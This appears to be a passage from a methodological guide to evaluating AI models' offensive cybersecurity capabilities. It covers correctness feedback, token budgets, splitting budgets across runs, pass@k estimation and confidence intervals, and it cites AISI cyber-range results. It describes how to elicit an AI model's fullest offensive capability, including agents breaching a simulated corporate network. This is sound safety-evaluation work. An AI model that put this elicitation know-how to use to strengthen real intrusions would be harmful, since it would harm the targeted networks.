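When the answer is a judgement that cannot be checked by running code, such as an account of what a piece of malware does, the model is in much the same position as the models Huang and colleagues tested.

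### What correctness feedback adds

The best measurement of the effect of correctness feedback comes from outside security. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, tasks from five benchmarks. Each model made five runs per task with correctness feedback and five with only a neutral acknowledgement. After each submission that didn't end the run, the model got the same prompt to refine its answer or try something substantially different. A run ended when the tokens ran out or when a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. Runs with feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer.

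The table shows how many percentage points the models gained between their first submission and the end of the run, with credit for any right answer along the way.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
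| HealthBench (medicine) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. FrontierMath had just 12 tasks, so a modest effect there could easily have gone undetected.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, so "incorrect" was the only new information they received. Models given this feedback kept looking and often found the right answer, whereas without it they soon settled on an answer, and 98% of runs ended because the model was repeating itself. This was the largest gain from correctness feedback, but it came on expert questions, where such feedback is hard to justify.

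On the software and command-line tasks, "without feedback" means only that models got no response from the checker. They could still run code, so the gains in that column are not evidence of unaided self-correction.

### Scoring the first, last or best submission

When the checker gives no feedback, a run can end with several different answers, and the evaluator has to choose which one to score. The first submission roughly shows what the model would do with a single attempt. The last is what a user would get by accepting the model's final answer. Scoring the best one assumes the user can test every answer and keep the one that works. With right-or-wrong feedback, the last and best submissions have the same score, because the run ends as soon as one is right.

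The gains in the table are calculated from the best submission. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that scoring the first or last submission instead made the largest difference on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. They report no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, and explain that models that reached a correct answer stayed with it. This explanation can apply only to scoring the last submission. Scoring the first must have lowered the result, because their figures show a gain of 12.7 points after the first submission.

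An evaluator could compromise between these rules by asking the model to nominate one answer at the end of the run. This gives credit for exploring several answers, but the model still has to recognise the right one. In a small pilot of a similar method, a language model chose the best of the submissions, which recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

### The comparison missing for security

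McFadyen and colleagues could not compare the two conditions on security tasks. The 71 capture-the-flag tasks and the cyber range came from earlier evaluations that were run only with correctness feedback, so these data don't show how much of a security score depends on that feedback.

Feedback may matter little on many capture-the-flag tasks, since flags often have a format the model can recognise. David and Gervais's results were the same after three submissions as after one, which fits this guess. Feedback would probably matter more for exploits that work on the model's copy of a target but fail on the checker's.

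*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap. It uses 60 branches, points where a program takes one path or another, deep in the code of 16 real programs. The model has to write an input that sends the program down a particular path. In one version, it has only the source code and gets no feedback on its input. In the other, it can query a verifier to learn how close its current input comes. Averaged over seven models in the same scaffold, the success rate was 19.3% without the verifier and 36.4% with it.

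Performance improved at both stages of the task. The share of runs that reached the right function rose from 62.6% to 75.2%. Among the runs that reached it, the share that also took the right branch rose from 30.8% to 48.4%.

The 17-point difference can't be attributed to correctness feedback alone, because the verifier also lets the model test an input, try again and see partial credit. Each model had only one run per task. Reaching a branch is also only one part of finding flaws, and most branches contain no flaw.

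Kimi-K2.6 scored 8.3% without the verifier and Kimi-K3 scored 25.0%, but both scored 35.0% with it. An evaluator who tested only with the verifier would have concluded that the two models were equally good. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model, gained only five percentage points, from 50.0% to 55.0%.

How much feedback helped also depended on the scaffold. Shi and colleagues tested five of the models in both Claude Code, the scaffold used for the main comparison, and a more basic scaffold called Terminus 2. The verifier raised the five models' average from 12% to 33% in Claude Code, but only from about 3% to 7% in Terminus 2. An evaluator who finds that feedback makes no difference should check that the scaffold lets the model use it.

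A real attacker would not have access to part of the verifier's signal. When an input fails to reach the right function, the verifier gives partial credit based on how closely the input's path through the program matches that of an input already known to work, which is what an attacker would be trying to find.

Partial credit is easier to defend as a way of scoring than as feedback to the model. *CyberBinGym* (2026) requires agents to find a flaw and then exploit it, and reports the two stages separately. Success rates were 64 to 79 percentage points higher for finding the flaw than for exploiting it. A single pass-or-fail score would have hidden the agents' success at finding flaws. Ristea and Mavroudis note a similar problem in their own results, where a model that aimed at the right part of the server with too short an input scored the same as one that had no idea. An evaluator can fix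 both problems without showing the points to the model.

### Carrying lessons into the next run

An evaluator who allows correctness feedback and fresh runs must also decide whether the model may learn from one run to the next. Wei and colleagues measured how much this helps Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model, on 36 InterCode CTF tasks from a competition for high-school students. A single run of up to 20 turns solved 58% of the tasks on average. Wei and colleagues then looked for the best score they could get with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The score rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%.

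Having the model rewrite its instructions after each failed run worked best. It beat plain restarts and needed only one extra model call per failure. Wei and colleagues conclude that scores based on restarts alone understate what an attacker could do, since attackers could easily adopt this method.

However, part of the 40% comes from the change of measure, because the baseline is a pass@1 while the improved score gives credit if any of several runs succeeds. Wei and colleagues also calculated the curves for the two retry methods differently. For restarts, they could average over many possible selections from 12 independent runs. Each rewritten run depends on the ones before it, so for rewriting they could only record whether a success had occurred by a given point in the sequence, which makes that curve noisier. With only 36 tasks, each one is also worth almost three percentage points. The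 advantage of rewriting is plausible, and *Mastermind* found something similar with newer models, but its exact size on these tasks means little.

When the attacker can't reset the target, rewriting after a failure comes too late. Wei and colleagues also tried training the model beforehand on records of its own successes at other tasks. Training on only 33 records improved its results on the test set. Longer training made its solutions less varied, so it did better on the practice tasks when given a single run but worse when given many runs.

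### Choosing an allowance

The evidence supports a fairly simple procedure.

1. **Start from what the person would see.** Write down what someone doing the real work would learn after a failed try, and give the model no more than that.

2. **Supply the evidence through the environment where possible.** If an attacker could test against a local copy, give the model a copy and let it test freely, then accept one submission or a few. The model then has to recognise success for itself.

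3. **Make sure guessing doesn't pay.** McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could work through the options. If the answer were a four-digit code, their limit of 999 submissions would let blind guessing succeed about one time in ten.

4. **Tell the model the rules and fix the scoring in advance.** The model should know how many submissions it has and whether it will learn the result of each. If it won't, score the last submission or one that it nominates, and keep the rest so that others can rescore the run.

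5. **Set the limit with a pilot.** On a sample of tasks, allow far more submissions than seem necessary and see when the successes dry up. Ristea and Mavroudis arrived at five this way, while the models on Humanity's Last Exam were still gaining after ten. Repeat the pilot for each new generation of models, and stop runs in which the model keeps submitting the same answer.

6. **Measure what the allowance is worth.** Run a sample again under the next stricter rule to see how much of the score depends on the extra information.

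## Setting the token budget and dividing it between long and short runs

A model can use feedback only while its run lasts. When a run reaches its limit without a correct answer, evaluators usually record a failure, whether the model was one command away from the flag or had made no progress.

The token budget used to matter less in security tests. According to AISI, earlier models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. Models released since November 2025 seem to be different, and the budget now has a large effect on the score.

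### How a limit cuts a run short

Limits in different units, such as turns and tokens, don't convert at a fixed rate. At every turn the model processes the whole conversation so far again, and an all-inclusive token budget counts those tokens each time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the model has processed about 1.3 million tokens after 50 turns and about 5 million after 100, so doubling the turns roughly quadruples the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found an even steeper rise when they used their own logs to convert published limits into tokens. Published limits for SWE-Bench Pro range from 50 to 250 turns, which they estimated at roughly 473,000 and 16 million tokens, a 34-fold increase in tokens for five times as many turns.

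A model also has a context window, the most text it can take in at once. At the same invented rate, a window of 200,000 tokens fills up after 200 turns, when the model has processed about 20 million tokens in total. If the run has to stop there, about 30 million tokens of a 50 million budget go unused.

Compaction avoids this by having the scaffold replace earlier turns with a summary written by the model when the conversation grows too long, so the run can continue. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. A summary can leave out something the model needs later, such as which approaches it has already ruled out, so a compacted run is not quite equivalent to one that keeps the full history. Without compaction, though, a long security run may end because the window is full, and the evaluator could mistake that for the limit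 of the model's ability.

### Reading a success curve

The cumulative success curve gives the score at every budget up to the limit. McFadyen and colleagues define it one run at a time. For run *i*, let *sᵢ* be the final credited score (1 for a success and 0 for a failure, on most tasks) and let *κᵢ* be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's own curve is

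*Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The curve for the whole evaluation is the average of *Sᵢ*(*t*) over all the runs.

In the invented serial-number task, two of the five runs succeeded. If one succeeded after 1.2 million tokens and the other after 3 million, the curve stays at 0% until 1.2 million, where it jumps to 20%, and then rises to 40% at 3 million. Evaluators usually plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor.

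One set of runs with a high limit therefore gives a score for every lower limit without further runs. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure ability, notes that these scores match those from separate runs at each budget only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen next. A model that knows it has two million tokens may work differently from one that knows it has fifty million. METR considers it unclear how large this effect is in practice. If it is large, the low-budget end of the curve understates what a model could do if it knew its budget was small.

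The curve also can't fall, because a run that succeeds once keeps counting as a success. It therefore doesn't show any harm from running longer, such as a model reaching the right answer and then abandoning it. A flat right-hand end shows only that no further runs succeeded under these rules. A cap on turns or a timeout can flatten the curve, just as a model running out of new approaches can.

It also helps to check whether the whole curve averages the same runs. In AISI's chart for its cyber range The Last Ones, the lines for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 average 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but five each from there to 100 million. Any bend in those lines near 10 million tokens might come from the change in sample.

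### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and the AI security company Irregular reported on runs with far larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Each used some of its own private security tasks, with compaction or a similar method, and compared models released before and during November 2025.

Success rates kept rising across this range, especially for the newer models. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, evaluators would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

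AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplied the budget by 20. If the pattern continued, another gain of the same size would require multiplying it by 20 again, to a billion tokens per run.

The study covered only security tasks, and AISI notes that results from METR suggest some software engineering tasks may not benefit in the same way. The two teams couldn't measure how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although the comparison of models in the same kind of scaffold suggests that the model matters. They also had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, so the points where the curves flatten might move with more data.

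*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that, in a joint exercise by national institutes, doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to one unnamed model's results on Cybench, even though the model regularly reached the limit. Reaching the limit is therefore a reason to try a larger budget, but it doesn't prove that a larger budget would help.

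In July 2026, AISI reported the effect of token budget as time horizons at an 80% success rate. Many published horizons use 50%, which gives longer times for the same model. For the best models at the time, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one other recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it relies on the suite's longest tasks, for which AISI has few measured human completion times. The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

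The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times, read from AISI's chart, of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's earlier estimate was 4.7 months, also at 2.5 million tokens, but it covered models going back to late 2024, so most of the difference between 4.7 months and 50 days is not due to the budget. The newer trends also rest on few data points because they cover only one year of frontier models.

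The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from additional tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each of the ten models gained per tenfold increase in budget once it had begun to solve tasks. Ranking the models by this gain gave almost the same order as ranking them by release date (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). A low token limit therefore holds back the newest models most and makes them look closer to their predecessors than they are.

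### The Last Ones

AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has the clearest minimum budget. The agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires exploring the network, breaking into machines, obtaining passwords or other credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. The agent works from a virtual machine with standard security-testing tools and is scored on the share of the 32 steps it completes.

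No model that AISI had tested by July 2026 completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have produced zero completions, however capable the models were. The step count would have made the cap's effect harder to notice, because a run that stops partway still gets a respectable partial score.

On this range, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models had stopped improving by 100 million tokens, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be stuck at a low level, while Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one, with an average of 22 steps in the runs AISI first published. Because a flat curve can reflect either situation, evaluators should report the level at which a model stopped improving as well as the fact that it stopped.

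### Why long tasks need large budgets

The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, so its high token minimum fits AISI's finding that tasks that take humans longer also need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed on each of 211 software engineering tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. The tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Longer tasks seem to require more work from the model, since AISI counted only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task and wasted effort therefore can't easily explain the pattern.

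The pattern is too rough for setting a precise budget. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The step from a minute to an hour is at least a hundredfold increase in tokens, whereas it would be only sixtyfold if tokens grew in proportion to time (a power of 1.0). The successful run that used the fewest tokens also comes from the luckiest or most efficient agent, so a typical run needs more. The pattern does predict that a fixed limit will cut off the longest tasks in the suite first.

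Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more computation to succeed at a given task from taking on larger tasks, which use more computation anyway. A curve averaged over a whole suite mixes the two, so it can rise because the model becomes more reliable on tasks it sometimes solves or because longer tasks finally have enough tokens to finish.

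*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that the number of tokens a model needs to succeed at a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on one task therefore follows a steep S-curve, staying near zero below a certain budget and then rising quickly. If this rise comes at many different budgets across a suite of tasks, the average success rate looks like a smooth, nearly straight line, because each doubling of the budget brings another group of tasks within reach.

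They model a run as a random walk, a series of small steps towards and away from the solution. Over a long run, the lucky and unlucky steps partly cancel out, which helps explain why runs on the same task tend to finish after similar amounts of work. This directly affects whether to make one long run or many short ones.

### One long run or several short ones

With a budget of 10 million tokens for a task, an evaluator could make one run of 10 million tokens, or make ten independent runs of 1 million and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. A single long run lets the model build on its earlier findings, while ten short runs give it ten chances to avoid a bad start and can be done in parallel.

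Whether long or short runs are better depends on how much the number of tokens needed to succeed varies between runs. In a hypothetical task, half of all runs would succeed within 4 million tokens and all would succeed eventually. We assume that the logarithm of the number of tokens needed follows a normal distribution.

| Range containing the middle two-thirds of runs | One run of 10 million | Ten runs of 1 million |
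|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 5.7 million tokens | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.6 to 10 million tokens | 84% | 50% |
| 0.4 to 40 million tokens | 65% | 96% |

In the first row, hardly any run can finish within a million tokens, so ten runs of that length achieve almost nothing. In the last row, some runs finish very early by luck, and ten short runs will probably include one. Jorgensen and colleagues found narrow variation, which suggests that many agent tasks are more like the first row.

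In real runs, the model can also make an early mistake from which it never recovers. If this happens in half of runs, a single long run has at most a 50% chance of success, while several shorter runs can have a higher combined chance if each is long enough to finish the task.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the trade-off between long and short runs on their five non-security benchmarks, but not on their security tasks. They cut off their existing runs at a tenth of the total budget and estimated the chance that at least one of ten such shortened runs would have succeeded.

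| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs sharing the budget | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | About 219,000 |
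| HealthBench | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | About 23,000 |

On the three benchmarks where models use tools in a persistent environment, splitting the token budget across several runs helped only near the top of the tested range. TerminalBench is probably the closest of the five benchmarks to security work, because the model operates a command line. With a total of 10 million tokens, ten runs did better on it than one long run. With a total below about 5 million, the single long run did better because each of the ten runs was too short.

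Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and some did worse. With the full budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath in one long run than in ten short ones, although this result comes from only 12 tasks. Opus 4.6 also did better in one long run on TerminalBench.

The comparison may favor short runs because it matches the tokens allowed, not the tokens used. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, nearly all the runs without feedback ended in repetition before using their full budget. Ten short runs can use tokens that one long run leaves unspent. These two benchmarks also showed by far the largest gains from splitting the budget. An evaluator who wants to know what a fixed amount of money buys should compare actual spending.

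For security, the March study offers indirect evidence for long runs. McFadyen and colleagues list it as using ten runs per task. If no run solved the late 8% of tasks within 10 million tokens, then splitting a budget of 50 million into five runs of 10 million would not have solved any of them. The case is even stronger for The Last Ones, a range that no model has completed within 10 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but each starts again from the first step. Nobody has shown how the two approaches compare across a full set of security tasks, including the many that models can solve quickly.

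Work in other fields suggests combining longer runs with more runs. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solved competitive programming problems either by repeatedly checking and refining one answer or by generating several in parallel. Refinement did better at every token budget, but its gains eventually levelled off. Running up to 16 such threads, each with 16 rounds of refinement, brought further gains. *WybeCoder* (2026), which tests models on writing code with a formal proof of correctness, found that the best division between more turns and more runs depended on the total budget and perhaps on the model's training.

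*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a way to decide when to start again. It measures solution quality with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. Independent tries gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten tries beats a single further try with odds of ten to one. A single agent session can gain faster than this at first, since it builds on its own work. Across the study's four benchmarks and four agent systems, the sessions' gains eventually slowed to at most a constant amount per tenfold increase in budget. The study bases the length of each parallel session on the last point at which a single session's advantage over independent tries disappears.

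This doesn't apply directly to capture-the-flag tasks, where one flag can't be better than another. But the underlying idea still applies, which is to let a run continue while it is using its tokens productively and use the remaining tokens for new runs.

### Choosing a budget

An evaluator can set a budget by running a pilot, plotting the curve and testing whether it is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the limit, which they call the cap, with

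*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score in percentage points. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, *g* is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the rate of the last doubling. They describe growth as weak when *g* is below 1. At 50 million tokens, all ten models were still above this threshold on the capture-the-flag tasks.

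The gain per tenfold increase in token budget is more informative than the raw gain, because scores can appear to plateau when the budget has grown only slightly. On TerminalBench, raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points, but at the same rate a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. That is not far below the 12 points that models gained on FrontierMath between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points, or only about 1 point per tenfold increase.

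Suppose an evaluator pilots 20 security tasks with five runs each, 100 runs in total, and a limit of 10 million tokens. The first three rows of this invented table come from the pilot, and the rest from later extensions.

| Budget | Runs that have succeeded | Slope over the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 31 | – |
| 5 million | 39 | 27 |
| 10 million | 46 | 23 |
| 20 million | 51 | 17 |
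| 40 million | 53 | 7 |
| 80 million | 53 | 0 |

At 10 million tokens, the slope is (46 − 39) / 0.301, or about 23 points per tenfold increase, so the budget is clearly too small. The evaluator should look at how the 54 failed runs ended. If 30 reached the limit and 24 stopped by themselves, extending those 30 could raise the score to 76% at most. If all 54 had stopped by themselves, a larger token budget would change nothing, and the evaluator should look for another cause, such as a scaffold that ends runs too early.

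The cleanest way to extend the pilot is to resume the 30 unfinished runs from their saved conversations and machine states. If the scaffold can't do this, the evaluator should rerun all the tasks with the higher limit. Rerunning only the failures and adding any new successes to the old ones would give a second attempt only to tasks that failed, so the evaluator couldn't separate the effect of a larger budget from the effect of a restart.

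The extended runs reach a slope of zero at 80 million tokens, but 100 runs are too few to be sure of a plateau. If the true success rate between 40 and 80 million tokens were 3%, a pilot of this size would still record no successes in that range about one time in twenty. A rate of 3% per doubling is a slope of 10. A single late success would have given a slope of 3.3, so with 100 runs any late success puts the slope above the threshold of 1. Even with the 71 tasks and five runs each that McFadyen and colleagues used, two late successes would put it above the threshold.

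If the money had run out at 20 million tokens, the evaluator could have accurately reported "at least 51% at 20 million tokens, with the score still rising by about 17 points per tenfold increase in tokens". Readers would then know that 51% is a lower bound, not the model's limit, and could use the slope to estimate roughly how much the evaluation might have missed.

Cost is less of an obstacle to long runs than their token counts might lead one to expect. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 on average for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, though a few approached $100. Much of the expense comes from repeating such runs over many tasks. Irregular suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. This method is suitable for estimating an attacker's spending, but the resulting budget can be too small for the hardest tasks a model can solve.

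A score at a small budget is also worth keeping. METR notes that a lower limit can help separate models when a higher one would let them all solve nearly everything, citing AISI's use of the 2.5-million-token limit as an example. The evaluator can calculate that score from the same long runs.

Short runs can also be enough to rank models. Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens per model. Jorgensen and colleagues could also tell successive generations of models apart by fitting a statistical model to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs can't replace long ones for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

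Finally, the pilot's logs can help evaluators decide how to divide the budget. Suppose that on 9 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the five runs succeeded within 2 million tokens. Five runs of 2 million tokens would then solve 45% of the tasks, against 46% for one run of 10 million. The two are nearly tied at that budget, but the curve for single runs is still climbing steeply, so additional tokens should go into longer runs. Once the curve flattens, as it seems to after 40 million tokens, any remaining tokens are better used for new runs.

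## Choosing the number of runs and estimating the success rate

Extra runs give a model more chances to succeed and give the evaluator a better estimate of how often it succeeds. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which gives an estimated success rate of 30%. An evaluator may also want to know the chance of at least one success in five runs, perhaps because an attacker could try five similar networks. They may also want to know how reliable both estimates are.

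### From counted successes to pass@k

The estimate of pass@1 is the share of runs that succeeded, 3/10 or 0.30. The estimate of pass@5 is the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain at least one success. This is better than checking whether any of the first five runs succeeded, which gives only a yes or no and ignores the other five. Ten runs form C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five. Seven runs failed, so C(7, 5) = 21 groups contain only failures. The other 231 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 231/252, or about 0.917.

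In general, if *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced this formula and proved that it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true pass@k if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times. Let *p* be the true chance that one run succeeds. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, and the expected value of the fraction is

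Σ C(*n* − *k*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

which is the chance that *k* runs all fail. The intuition is that every group of *k* runs is itself a fair test of *k* runs, so averaging over the groups introduces no error in either direction.

The shortcut of putting the estimated 0.30 straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ underestimates pass@5 on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to drawing five runs with replacement, so the same failed run can be drawn more than once. The table shows what both methods would give for a model whose true single-run rate is 30%, and whose true pass@5 is therefore 0.832.

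| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 15% | 0.996 to 1 | 0.969 to 1 |
| Average | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

With three successes the shortcut is exactly right, because the estimated rate equals the true one. But the evaluator cannot know this, and averaged over all possible outcomes the shortcut is about seven points too low. This error shrinks as *n* grows, so a model can seem to improve simply because someone ran it more often.

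The formula needs at least *k* runs, and it returns 1 whenever fewer than *k* of them failed. It works better with more than *k* runs. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@*k* for *k* up to 100, and Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI computed its pass@12 for o3 and o4-mini from 16 runs.

One set of *n* runs is enough to estimate pass@*k* for every *k* up to *n*, but the model's settings may suit small values of *k* better than large ones, or the reverse. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More randomness makes each try a little worse but the tries more varied.

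### Why the average success rate is not enough

The evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Averaging first loses information that pass@k depends on.

An average pass@1 of *a* is compatible with any pass@k from *a* to 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ, depending on how success rates vary across tasks. If a model solves each of ten tasks 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If it always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 30%, because extra runs change nothing. The earlier range for o3-mini's single-run score in *HonestCyberEval* comes from using these bounds to infer pass@1 from pass@k.

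Real sets of tasks usually fall somewhere between the extremes. Claude Opus 5.5's 67.1% pass@1 on *CWE-bench* would imply a pass@4 of nearly 99% if all the tasks were equally hard for it, but the measured figure was 79.2%. The model seems to have failed many of the same tasks in all four runs. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that their model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try. Treating all three as equally hard, with the average probability of 0.36, would predict a pass@10 of 99%. Calculating pass@10 for each problem and then averaging the results gives 63%.

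### What ten runs can establish

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a count of successes, the exact version (called Clopper–Pearson) includes every success rate at which the observed result would not be too surprising. With three successes in ten runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

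The uncertainty carries over to pass@5. If the true single-run rate is 7%, pass@5 is about 29%, and if the rate is 65%, pass@5 is above 99%. So the estimate of 0.917 for a single task is far too uncertain to justify three decimal places.

Too few runs also make comparisons between models unreliable. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the same range in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. If the two models were equally good, each completing the range 45% of the time, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. Gaps that could be due to chance are also common in ordinary leaderboards. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

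The choice of interval matters most at the extremes.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 of 10 | 95% interval for 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2% to 58% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 0% to 28% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% |

The normal approximation adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed success rate. When every run fails, the interval has zero width, which implies certainty that the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with a known true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval safe but usually wider than necessary. Their warning covers evaluations with fewer than a few hundred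 questions, which includes most sets of security tasks.

The column for no successes matters most to a safety evaluator. If the true rate is 26%, ten runs will all fail about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is 0.049. An evaluator who sees ten failures can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. (The table gives 31% because a two-sided interval splits the permitted error between its two ends.) As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* failures in a row is about 3/*n*.

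A rate well below that limit can still matter. If a model succeeds in 5% of runs, an evaluator who makes ten runs has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 50 has a 92% chance of at least one.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

This section has so far covered how a model does on one task. Evaluators usually want to make a broader claim, but runs on one task are poor evidence of how the model would do on any other task.

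NIST, the US standards agency, published advice on this in February 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) cover the statistics in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and NIST's *New Report* summarises the main distinction, which is between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Their estimates can be nearly the same, but they need different error bars.

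For generalized pass@1, with *T* tasks and *n* runs of each, the squared standard error is roughly

*B*/*T* + *W*/(*Tn*),

where *B* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term.

Both invented sets of ten tasks have a pass@1 of 30%. With ten runs of each task, an evaluator who treated all 100 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for either set. That is correct for the set in which the model solves each task 30% of the time, because *B* is zero. In the set with three certain successes and seven certain failures, all the variance is between tasks, so the standard error is about 14.5 points, the same as for ten independent runs, however many times the evaluator runs each task. If the claim covers only those ten tasks, though, the second set's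 pass@1 has no uncertainty, because repeating the runs would always give the same result.

AISI's time horizon estimates have the same limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks in every run, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so a hundred more runs on those tasks would add almost no information. AISI warns that a larger sample of tasks might include long ones that are harder or easier for models.

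Tasks that resemble each other cause the same trouble one level up. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it with the design effect, a formula from survey research. If tasks come in groups of *m* from the same source, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

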